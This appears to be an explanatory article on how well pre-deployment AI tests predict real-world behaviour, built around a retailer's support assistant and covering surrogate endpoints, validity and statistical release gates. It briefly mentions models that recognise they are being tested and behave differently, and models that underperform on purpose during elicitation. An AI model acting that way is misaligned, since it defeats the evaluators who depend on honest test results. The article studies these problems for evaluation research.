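# How well pre-deployment tests predict AI behaviour when the deployment context is only partly known

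## What a pre-deployment test is asked to predict

Pre-deployment testing means trying out an AI system before its release to judge how it will behave once people use it. Developers, outside auditors and government institutes pose questions, set tasks or stage conversations, and then score what the system produces. Companies and regulators act on those scores, although the behaviour they care about will occur later, under conditions they only partly know.

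An *evaluation*, or test, is a pre-release procedure that measures what a system can do or tends to do. *Deployment* is the use of the system by real people or organisations, including the staff of the company that built it.

Suppose a retailer wants to put a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant consists of a large language model (a program trained on text to write replies), the retailer's policy documents and a connection to the order database. The retailer wants to know how often the assistant will mislead customers. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, says that a model that invents a historical fact in general conversation may invent a refund policy when it serves customers. It adds that a model that can also take actions may process the wrong refund or claim to have done something it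 has not done.

The *target outcome* is the effect in deployment that the retailer wants the test to predict, which here is how often real customers are misled. Nobody can observe this before release, so the retailer writes 1,000 customer questions, collects the assistant's replies and has a second language model mark each reply as misleading or not. Suppose the second model flags 12 replies. That count is a *surrogate*, a measurement that stands in for the target outcome. Expressed as a *prevalence*, the frequency of a behaviour, it is 1,200 per 100,000 replies.

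A surrogate can measure something very different from its target. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) also uses a support agent as its running example. The test scores the text of each sampled reply on whether it resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is whether the problem stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Developers commonly check that the automatic marker agrees with human markers, or that a test ranks different models as people would. Schultzberg argues that neither check links a change in the score to a change in the outcome, and a surrogate needs that link if a company is to release changes on test results alone.

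### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Pre-deployment tests broadly measure either capability, which is what a system can do when someone pushes it to do its best, or propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. *Capability* has a fairly settled meaning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is harder to determine before release. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines propensities as the behaviours a system tends to display in real-world deployment, under real prompts and with its safety mechanisms in place. On that definition, testers cannot observe a propensity directly in the laboratory, so every propensity test is a forecast of behaviour in deployment.

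For the retailer, a capability test would give the assistant the policy documents and a difficult question, and check whether it can find the right rule. The result predicts an upper limit on performance. A propensity test would ask it ordinary questions, including some that the documents do not answer, and count how often it makes something up. That result is supposed to predict the rate at which it will do so in deployment. An assistant can do well on the capability test and badly on the propensity test, because an assistant that can find the right rule may still invent one when there is none.

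When the stakes are higher, testers also need both kinds of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says they need to measure dangerous capabilities to assess certain hazards, and propensities to assess how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure, which is a reason not to infer one from the other. Regulation has begun to cover both. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for advanced models has developers examine propensities, such as the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), alongside capabilities.

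The two kinds also call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. Psychologists who design exams often model the chance of success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. More ability always helps. With a tendency, both too much and too little can hurt, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

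P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. One of the measured tendencies, ultracrepidarianism, is the habit of answering without the knowledge to do so, which is what worries the retailer. An assistant with too much of it invents refund rules, while one with too little sends customers away with questions it could have answered.

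In their experiments on six families of language models, tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. This is encouraging but limited evidence about deployment, because the researchers used prompts to push the models towards each extreme. Strong tendencies produced by explicit instructions may carry over from one test to another more readily than the weaker tendencies a developer has to detect.

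The instruments are also still coarse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies. A language model wrote the 8,376 questions, each for an intended range of the tendency. A second model, which saw only the question and the scoring guide, recovered the exact range in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. This check tested the labels and did not measure any AI system's propensities.

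### Which claim the result is to support

Whether the retailer's test is a good one depends on what the retailer concludes from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of AI testing on this idea, which it takes from psychology. It quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single result may support some inferences but not others, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the testers measured.

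Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a *criterion*, which one can measure directly, from a *construct*, an abstract property such as reasoning or trustworthiness that one can measure only through indicators. The 12 flagged replies in 1,000 could support three claims, each broader than the last.

The retailer might claim only that the marking model will flag about 1.2% of replies to further questions of the same sort. The test measures this rate directly, so the main worry is whether the 1,000 questions cover the range of such questions. If the claim has to hold elsewhere, say for questions in another language, it also needs *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting where it was obtained.

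A stronger claim would be that about 1.2% of replies will mislead actual customers. The test did not measure this, so the claim depends on the test's *predictive validity*, which is how well its results forecast the target outcome. The usual evidence is a record of past test scores compared with past outcomes.

The retailer might instead advertise the assistant as honest. Honesty is a construct, so the claim needs *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures the property its makers say it measures. Scores should agree with other tests of honesty and should not simply reflect something else, such as how well the assistant reads long documents.

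Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same analysis to a real test, GPQA, which is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They judge that the evidence published with it reasonably supports claims about questions of that type. But they find no evidence of predictive validity, because nobody had compared the scores with later performance on specialised assessments. They find even weaker support for claims about general reasoning.

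They also allow that a test may be useful for prediction even when people disagree about what it measures. This should suit the retailer, who needs a predictive score more than a theory of honesty. But a purely empirical link between score and outcome comes from particular conditions, and without some account of why it held, there is little reason to trust it after those conditions change.

### How the conditions of use differ from the conditions of the test

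*Context* means everything around the model that can change its behaviour: inputs, users, instructions, tools, memory and oversight. A deployment context is *partly known* when the developer can sample or describe some of its features before release but not others. Most deployment contexts are partly known.

The most familiar source of forecast error is *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of situations in the test and the mix in use. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), organisations have time to test only a subset of the tasks a system will face, and real tasks are typically more complex and varied than curated ones. Distribution shift can make a forecast wrong even if the model behaves identically in the test and in use. Suppose the retailer's documents fail to answer 100 of the 1,000 test questions, and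 all 12 misleading replies come from those 100. The assistant then invents an answer to 12% of unanswerable questions. If a quarter of real questions are unanswerable, the rate of misleading replies in *production traffic*, the real conversations a deployed system handles, will be 3,000 per 100,000, compared with the 1,200 the test implied. The *multiplicative error*, the larger rate divided by the smaller, is 2.5. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise current propensity tests partly because a single summary score depends on the mix of situations the designers happened to choose.

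The system around the model also matters. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the same way its users do, with the same filters, tools and stored conversation history, and to reproduce the tools' outputs faithfully. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, calls for risk assessment to cover the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available during use, "as reasonably foreseeable". The qualification is necessary because a developer who sells access to a model often does not know what its customers will build.

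People adapt to a system once they have it. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, point out that many effects of AI come from how people adjust to it, misuse it or rely on it too much. In their example, a rail operator uses software to rank job applicants. The ranking may sway recruiters through its scores, but also because busy staff look at whoever appears at the top of the screen. No score computed from the model's output would reveal this effect of screen position. Similarly, shoppers might learn which complaints produce a refund, and support staff might stop checking what the assistant has promised.

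Singapore AISI warns that a language model used to mark replies may be inconsistent between runs and may share the biases of the system it marks. Schultzberg notes that adding test items reduces random error, but if the marker treats two versions of a system differently, the comparison between them is biased, and extra items only make the biased figure more precise.

The last difference is what the model infers about its own situation. A model with *evaluation awareness* can recognise that it is being tested, so it could behave differently in a test than in deployment. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, raises this possibility in its textbook.

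For the retailer, these differences sort roughly as follows.

| What can differ | What the retailer knows before release | What it can estimate | What nobody can know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Its own policies and products | The share of each type of question, from old support tickets | Questions that a later product recall or strike will bring |
| Instructions, tools, memory | The set-up on launch day | How the assistant copes with faulty tools, from simulated faults | Later changes to connected software |
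| Users | Who can reach the assistant | How newcomers phrase questions and whether they believe the replies, from a trial with volunteers | Habits that form over months, including misuse |
| Scoring | The marking rules | How often the marking model agrees with human experts | How many customers will act on a false reply |
| What the model infers | The wording and layout of the test | How often the model states that it is in a test | What cues it will find in live traffic, and whether they will alter its replies |

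The estimates in the middle are less reliable than they look. Old support tickets, for instance, record what customers asked human staff, and customers may write quite differently when addressing a machine.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer a rule for deciding what kind of evidence each gap needs. *Task assumptions* concern the conversations themselves, for example that test questions resemble those of real patients. Researchers can check these by collecting a sample of real conversations and comparing its distribution with the test's, though a match on the features they compare does not prove a match on the features that matter. *Outcome assumptions* concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether a patient follows the advice. Checking these requires behavioural experiments or trials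 with real outcomes, because no set of test questions can settle them. Raman and colleagues propose that test designers publish their assumptions on a standard card, and that each prospective user of the results then mark which hold in their own setting.

### An early list of assumptions

An earlier version of the proposal to write assumptions down comes from work on catastrophic risk. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the tests developers use to show that a model cannot help with tasks such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Testers first list the ways the model could cause harm. They then devise proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back release or further training until the risk has been dealt with. If the model fails, the developer concludes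 that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and defend three assumptions behind that conclusion:

- **Threat coverage.** The testers have considered every relevant route to harm.
- **Validity of the proxy tasks.** A model that fails the proxy must also fail at the real thing. An unforeseen path to the same harm breaks the inference.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The testers have drawn out the model's full ability, so that a failure reflects a real limit and not a poor prompt or a model that underperforms on purpose.

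They think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is a human misusing the model, because testers can consult experts on what such people would attempt and can give themselves advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify adequate elicitation or the validity of the proxies when the danger is a model causing harm on its own initiative. They also expect threat coverage to be much harder to defend in that case, since the model might find routes to harm that no human had thought of. Forecasts about models that do not yet exist need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

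They propose that outside experts review the declared assumptions, and that development of a high-risk system stop unless those assumptions hold with very high probability. They acknowledge that several of the assumptions cannot meet that standard today, so for risks from autonomous systems the rule would come close to a general halt. Salaudeen and colleagues are less strict, arguing that an imperfect test can still support a narrower claim. Both groups agree that a result with unjustified assumptions supports few conclusions beyond the test itself, but they disagree about what a developer may do until the assumptions are justified.

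The 2024 list also omits frequency, because it covers only whether a model can do something at all. The retailer already knows that its assistant can mislead people and needs to know how often it will. An estimate of that frequency depends on how closely the test resembles ordinary use as well as on how hard the testers pushed. One advantage of predicting a frequency is that people can check it later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers state expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with what users then encounter.

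## When one measurement can stand in for another

Medical researchers often have to judge a treatment before the outcome they care about has occurred. A trial of a heart drug may need many patients and several years to show a difference in deaths, but blood pressure responds much sooner. Researchers therefore often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, in place of the true endpoint. Their statistical work on when this is legitimate also applies to tests of AI systems, with a software update taking the place of the drug.

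### Why a correlate is not a surrogate

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a measurement as a surrogate for the true endpoint if a test of whether treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true endpoint. This requires more than a good correlation between the two, which was a common justification for using a surrogate.

He turned this definition into conditions that researchers can check. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome, a simplified version is

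P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S) and P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

The first condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. The second is that the surrogate must predict the outcome at least somewhat. Prentice stated both in terms of the rate of deaths or other events at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then. He also excluded cases where a treatment changes the surrogate but the effects of those changes cancel out exactly, leaving the average risk the same.

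A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the second condition. Tumour shrinkage may correlate with longer survival, for instance, but a cancer drug could shrink the tumour and still kill the patient through its toxicity. Two patients with the same tumour response would then face different risks of death depending on their treatment.

The first condition also means that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thought it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all, and cited a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol all improved without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

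A trial of heart-rhythm drugs published in the same year had a worse result. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors could reasonably hope that suppressing the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs initially suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure while taking a drug. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final count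 as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Deaths would have fallen if the change in extra beats had accounted for the drugs' whole effect on survival and fewer beats had meant less risk. The result did not settle how the third drug, moricizine, affected survival. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators then compared moricizine with its own placebo in a second trial.

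### The surrogate paradox in a software update

Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcomes worse. A software update can easily cause this.

Suppose the retailer with the customer-support assistant scores each version by the percentage of sampled replies that a marking model judges correct. Experience suggests that each extra point raises the percentage of cases resolved by 0.2 points. An update raises the score by 5 points, so the retailer expects a gain of 5 × 0.2 = 1 point. But the update also makes replies longer, and some customers give up reading and phone the helpline, which lowers the percentage resolved by 2 points. The net effect is 1 − 2 = −1 point, so the retailer has released an update that resolves fewer cases.

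The figure of 0.2 can be accurate because, under either version, customers who receive better replies have their problem solved more often. But Prentice's first condition fails, because when two replies have the same mark, the one from the new version is less likely to resolve the case. The retailer could repair this forecast by adding reply length to the surrogate, but the next update might affect resolution through tone or speed instead.

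Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe a worse version of this problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Models used as graders often reward longer and more elaborate replies regardless of quality, so the change that annoys users may also raise the score.

### From individual conversations to whole updates

Prentice's condition concerns individual patients within a trial, whereas a company that releases updates needs changes in the test score to predict changes in the outcome. Schultzberg separates this trial-level claim from three others that people make when they call a test valid:

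| Level of validity | What the comparison covers | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Individual replies | The marking model agrees with human markers |
| Cross-system | Different models | The test ranks models as human preferences do |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Surrogate and outcome, measured on the same users |
| Trial-level | Updates | Changes in score paired with changes in outcome, over many past updates |

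At the trial level, each past update corresponds to one clinical trial. Developers measure its change in outcome with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns live users to the old or the new version. Unit-level validity is Prentice's criterion. A developer usually cannot check it before release because no single unit has both measurements: the test scores replies to stored questions, while the outcome is measured on real customers.

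Schultzberg uses two small constructions to prove that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. In both, T is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and δ is how much an update raises the score.

Suppose an update changes a model's version T from 0 to 1. Let the test score be S = δT + noise and the deployment outcome be Y = (c/δ)S + noise. For each update, δ is 1 or 2 and c is −1 or +1, each chosen independently with equal probability. Within each update, the version affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But the update changes the average outcome by (c/δ) × δ = c, which doesn't depend on δ. An update therefore has a 50% chance of doing harm whether it raises the score by 1 point or 2.

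For the second, let S = δT + noise and Y = δT + separate noise. Every update changes the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the change in score perfectly predicts the change in outcome. But Prentice's condition fails, because an individual's score is only a noisy sign of which version that person received, and knowing the version would improve the prediction.

The first construction is artificial, since a better score helps customers in half of the updates and hurts them in the other half, and few products are likely to be that erratic. It still shows that one live experiment, however thorough, cannot justify the next update, because nobody can tell from a single update how much the relation between the score and the effect on customers varies. The second construction is more encouraging for developers, because in that case they don't need the evidence they are unable to collect.

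### Learning the relation from noisy records

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a team collects its past updates, along with the measured changes in score and outcome for each. Schultzberg summarises the strength of the relation with R², the share of the variation in true outcome effects that a straight-line prediction from the true score effects would explain.

The measured effects are noisy, however, because every test has a limited number of questions and every live experiment a limited number of users. Noise makes the relation look weaker than it is. The observed value tends towards

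κ_S × κ_Y × R²,

where each κ is the true variance between updates divided by the sum of true variance and noise variance. In Schultzberg's illustration, which uses invented figures for a support agent, the score effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so κ_S = 4/5 = 0.8. The outcome effects have 0.09 of each, so κ_Y = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then shows up as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team might discard a useful test.

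Subtracting the known noise variances before computing R² corrects for the downward bias that noise causes. In simulations with 200 past updates, as much noise as signal and a true R² of 0.5, the raw estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected estimate was too high by 0.03.

The same correction can make a poor test look good if the records are unsuitable. It assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may be false if a team scores the same conversations it uses to measure outcomes. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 0.98. The correction can also overestimate R² if the records contain only updates that had already passed an informal check. In a case that Schultzberg calculates, a true R² of 0.6 then appears to be 1. Many company records probably have this second problem, since teams seldom run live experiments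 on changes that looked bad beforehand.

### A rule for releasing, dropping or testing an update

Once a team knows the relation, it can decide what to do with a new update from its test score. Let X be the measured change in score and τ_Y the true, unknown change in outcome. Schultzberg's rule, or *gate*, has three branches:

- release ("ship") the update if P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α;
- drop ("kill") it if P(τ_Y > 0 | X) ≤ α;
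- otherwise run an A/B test.

The team chooses α, the risk of a wrong decision it will accept. To calculate the probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects on score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. For a measured change x, the expected change in outcome is then

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A)(x − μ_S).

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past updates on score and outcome, Ω_SY is the covariance of the true effects, and A is the variance of the score effects including noise. The outcome varies around m(x) with variance v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY²/A, where Ω_YY is the variance of the true outcome effects. The risk of harm is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A noisier test makes A larger, which flattens the slope of m(x) and moves every prediction closer to μ_Y.

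In the support-agent illustration, with α at 10%, the team releases updates that gain at least 2.94 points and rejects those that lose at least 3.02. This lets the team release 14% of updates and reject 6% without a live experiment. The other 80% still need one, even though an R² of 0.6 indicates a fairly strong relation. Halving the test noise lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points, and raising R² to 0.9 lowers it to 1.85.

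These thresholds assume that the next update comes from the same population as past ones, that measurement errors average zero and are unrelated between score and outcome, that the team knows how large the errors are, and that the true effects are jointly normal. Schultzberg broke these assumptions one at a time in simulation. Skewed or heavy-tailed effects made little difference. But when one update in five came from a hidden group with a weak and shifted link between score and outcome, 26% of released updates were harmful, although the thresholds were meant to keep that share to 10% at most. The estimate of R² was still nearly right, so it would not have revealed the problem.

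Small samples can also cause a gate to miss its target. In simulations where every assumption held, a gate with a target of 5% harmful releases missed it in 20% of histories with 100 past updates and in 6% of those with 400.

The only application to real data uses headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed different readers different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg took 183 headline changes and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. The fitted release threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 100, so the gate sent all 183 changes to a live experiment.

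Schultzberg notes that clarity and clicks are different things. The exercise shows that the method can block every change when the score is uninformative. It doesn't show how often a well-matched test would pass, and the paper has no real case in which a change passed the gate.

### When the marking model treats two versions differently

All of this assumes that the measured effect on the score is accurate apart from random noise. But a marking model that treats two versions differently can bias that measurement enough to reverse the sign of the effect.

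Suppose the old version gives a good reply 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2 points. The marking model recognises 90% of good replies as good and 95% of bad replies as bad. If it is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain shrinks to 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. Such uniform shrinkage does no harm, since the team learned the relation on the same scale. Now let the new version write in a style that the marking model appreciates slightly less, so that it recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies. The measured scores become

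old: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
new: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

and the improvement appears as a loss of 0.25 points. If the team knew only that the accuracies might differ by up to 3 points, the true effect could lie anywhere between −3.8 and +3.2. Human marks on a sample of replies from both versions would narrow this range, because they reveal how accurate the marking model is on each. Marks on the old version alone would not.

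### Whether a new model generation is one more update

Schultzberg calls the first assumption, that past and future updates are draws from one population, the strongest in the paper. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. It is plausible when the next update is one more in a long series of small edits to the assistant's instructions, but much less so when the retailer replaces the underlying language model with its successor, which may change the length, tone and accuracy of the assistant's answers and its use of tools all at once.

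The constructed update from earlier had a measured gain of 5 points but a true effect of −1. In Schultzberg's illustrative gate, that measured gain implies a risk of harm of about 1.5%, so the gate releases the update. Outcome effects in the illustration average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts a loss of one point 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. The update almost certainly came from a different population from the one in the illustration, but its test score doesn't show this.

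Mixing small edits and model replacements in one record can make the score look more predictive than it is for either kind of change. For example, the score effect might be unrelated to the outcome effect within each kind, while one kind averages 3 points above the overall mean on both measures and the other 3 points below. If the variance within each group is 1, the pooled R² is 0.81, entirely because the group averages differ. Schultzberg regards validation across different models as the extreme case of this error, since it pools systems of very different ability and then applies the result to marginal changes.

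In a further simulation, Schultzberg assumed an R² of 0.72 for instruction edits and 0.02 for model replacements, which are illustrative values that nobody has measured. The pooled R² was 0.27. A gate fitted to the pooled record, with a target of 5%, released about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6% of those releases were harmful. A gate fitted only to model replacements set its threshold at 13.5 points and sent all of them to a live experiment.

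It is therefore sound to treat model generations as a separate class, but doing so leaves little data. A product team may have made hundreds of small edits, but it will have replaced its underlying model only a few times. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that even 100 past cases are rather few.

Prentice allowed, however, that evidence for a surrogate might extend to a broader set of related treatments. For example, a definition of advanced breast cancer that worked as a surrogate in one screening programme might also work in others of the same type. A developer could similarly argue that a new model, trained in much the same way as its predecessors and placed in the same product, affects customers through the same channels. The developer would need evidence about those channels, such as reply length, refusals and tool errors all staying within the range of past updates.

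Schultzberg also proposes two statistical checks. One compares the slope of the relation across kinds of update, and the other predicts the outcomes of updates left out of the fitting. Both require outcomes from updates of the new kind, which the developer lacks. Unless the argument about channels is unusually strong, the developer should not treat a new generation as a draw from the old class. Its test scores can help the developer decide what to try first, but deciding whether to release it requires a live trial or, where a trial would be too dangerous, bounds that hold across unknown contexts.

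### Missing outcomes and audit experiments

Once a team starts using a valid gate, it runs live experiments only on updates with middling scores (between about −3.0 and +2.9 points in the illustration). It releases higher-scoring updates without measuring their effects, so it stops collecting outcomes for the decisions that could harm users.

Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the data from the remaining experiments can rule out any rate of harm among the released updates, from 0% to 100%, because every rate is consistent with the same data.

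One likely cause of a break in the relation is developers learning to optimise for the test. Schultzberg simulated a product in which, from the seventh period on, true score gains beyond 2 points reduced the outcome. The gate still released about 19 of 150 candidate updates per period, but around 31% of those released, or roughly six per period, were now harmful, three times the promised rate. Because scores are noisy, a few of the affected updates still fell in the tested range, but a statistical monitor on the remaining experiments detected the break in only 1.7% of runs.

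The repair is to still run A/B tests on a random sample of the updates that the gate would release. Because the sample is random, these *audit experiments* represent all the releases. In the illustration, released updates should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a smaller average gain in the audits is a warning. When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases, it detected the break in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after the break began. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 per run to 23.

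An audit rate of 40% is far more than an occasional spot check, but it is less of a burden than it sounds, because the update can go out to most users while a small group keeps the old version for comparison. A team that releases few updates based on test results will need a high audit rate to learn anything, though it was saving few experiments anyway. Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question. Another way to check predictions against outcomes is to compare forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in production traffic, as OpenAI has done. This checks how often a behaviour occurs, but not the effect of a particular change.

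### Calibrating a surrogate on a small set of true outcomes

A team without a long history of updates can instead measure a hard-to-measure outcome in a small share of cases, learn to predict it from scores that are easier to collect, and use those predictions for the remaining cases. Two recent methods do this, with different requirements for the new setting.

Landesberg and Narayan start from a large set of replies that a marking model has scored. They buy trusted labels for a small part of the set, say 5%, and fit a curve f that converts a score S, together with features X such as reply length, into an expected label. For a new configuration of the system, the average of f(S, X) estimates the average true label Y. The error of this estimate is exactly the average of Y − f(S, X) under the new configuration, so the method works for averages if and only if

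E_new[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

This condition is weaker than Prentice's, and a team can check it by labelling a few replies from the new configuration. If the average error differs from zero, the team must recalibrate or report no value. The check can fail even if the questions are identical, because the new configuration may produce replies in a style that the marking model overrates. It can also pass because errors cancel out, for instance if the curve's estimates are too high for refund questions and too low for delivery questions. When that matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately across the range of scores.

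In a test on 4,961 user questions and five configurations, the method put 99% of pairs of configurations in the right order with labels for only 5% of cases, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The usual 95% confidence intervals, computed from raw scores, never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The curve overrated one deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31, and the check exposed the error.

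The trusted labels in this experiment came from another language model, GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap model's marks can predict those of an expensive one. They don't show whether the marks predict what happens to users, which is harder to establish.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) uses a language model to predict how a person would respond to one version of a product, given a description of that person. A human experiment then supplies real responses Y to pair with the simulated responses Y*. The researchers use these pairs to learn μ(X, Y*), the average real response among people with personal characteristics X and simulated response Y*. The estimated effect of a change is the average of μ under the new version minus its average under the old.

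The simulated people need not behave like real ones for this to work, but two assumptions must hold. *Surrogacy*, which is Prentice's first condition, means that given X and Y*, the version has no further effect on the real response. *Comparability* means that the relation between simulated and real responses is the same in the new simulation as in the human experiment. The human data must also cover the kinds of cases that the simulation produces. Random variation in the model's answers makes surrogacy less plausible, so Persson and colleagues average several answers per case.

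Persson and colleagues also used Upworthy's experiments, selecting 417 in which one headline asked a question and the other did not. Among real readers, the question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. Before calibration, the simulation gave a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The best calibrated simulation gave a drop of 0.079 points. They say that calibration closes the gap, and the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the estimate is still only about two-thirds of the real effect.

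The two methods differ most in what a developer can verify about a new setting. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the average error there is zero, and they test this with labels from that setting. Persson and colleagues can test surrogacy only on changes for which human responses already exist, and they point out that it may fail on a new change even if it passed on earlier ones. Their simulation of this is not very persuasive, because the calibrated estimate had a proportionally smaller error for the new change (0.14 on a true effect of 0.72) than for the familiar one (0.12 on 0.30). The concern is still valid, because a new change can affect people in a way that no earlier change did.

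For the retailer, the advantage of the first method depends on which outcome it wants to predict. Experts can label the new version's replies before release, so the retailer can audit a forecast of their judgement. It cannot do this for a forecast of whether cases stay resolved for seven days, because customers must use the new version first. For that outcome, either method requires a pilot with real people.

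Persson and colleagues work out how large the pilot should be by minimising

n·c + N·ℓ·P(the estimate is wrong by more than κ),

where n is the number of people in the pilot, c the cost of exposing each of them, N the number of eventual users, ℓ the loss per user from a wrong release, and κ the smallest error that matters. The probability of error falls as the pilot grows. A pilot is worth more when a wrong release is costly, when the human data overlap poorly with the new setting, and when the change is unlike anything in the calibration data. Simulated users promise the greatest savings for unfamiliar changes, which are also the ones that most need real users.

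## Predicting behaviour when part of the deployment context is unknown

A pilot with real customers covers only the questions they ask while it runs. The retailer with the support assistant may run a pilot in spring and still know little about December, when gift orders and late parcels bring different questions. If the retailer knows how common each kind of question will be in December and has tested every kind, it can calculate a failure rate. If some kinds are untested, the results only narrow the rate to a range, often a wide one, and a more precise figure requires an assumption.

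### Reweighting test results to match real use

Suppose the retailer sorts questions into groups, has measured a failure rate r_g in each group g, and knows the share w_g of each group in real traffic. The predicted overall rate R is the average of the group rates, weighted by those shares:

R = Σ w_g × r_g.

Suppose the retailer tests 500 questions about deliveries and 500 about refunds. The assistant misleads the customer in 5 of the delivery cases (1%) and 30 of the refund cases (6%), so the raw average is 3.5%. But old tickets show that 90% of real questions concern deliveries. Weighting the two rates accordingly gives a prediction of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%, so the raw average was too high by a factor of 2.3. Any test that deliberately includes many hard cases needs this correction.

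Reweighting works under two conditions. Every group that occurs in use must appear in the test, and each group's failure rate must be the same in both. The second condition easily fails when the groups are too coarse. If all the refund questions in the test were about domestic orders, but half of the real ones are about orders from abroad, the 6% may be wrong, and correct weights won't fix it. Finer groups reduce this risk but leave fewer test questions in each, which makes the rates noisier.

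It also matters which features define the groups. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for research into when people can anticipate the results of using AI, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six average 62.5% performance over roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are, but these conditions affect the systems differently. System A's performance depends on the bends and system B's on the fog, so someone who wants to use A in the mountains needs to know the mix of bends there and can ignore the fog. For two of the other systems, neither feature gives a simple pattern, so reweighting by either feature alone would not help much.

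The weights can also go out of date, because the mix of inputs changes after release. OpenAI has measured this effect for its own forecasts. Shares taken from last year's tickets are therefore a prediction of the mix after release.

### Carrying a result over to a different setting

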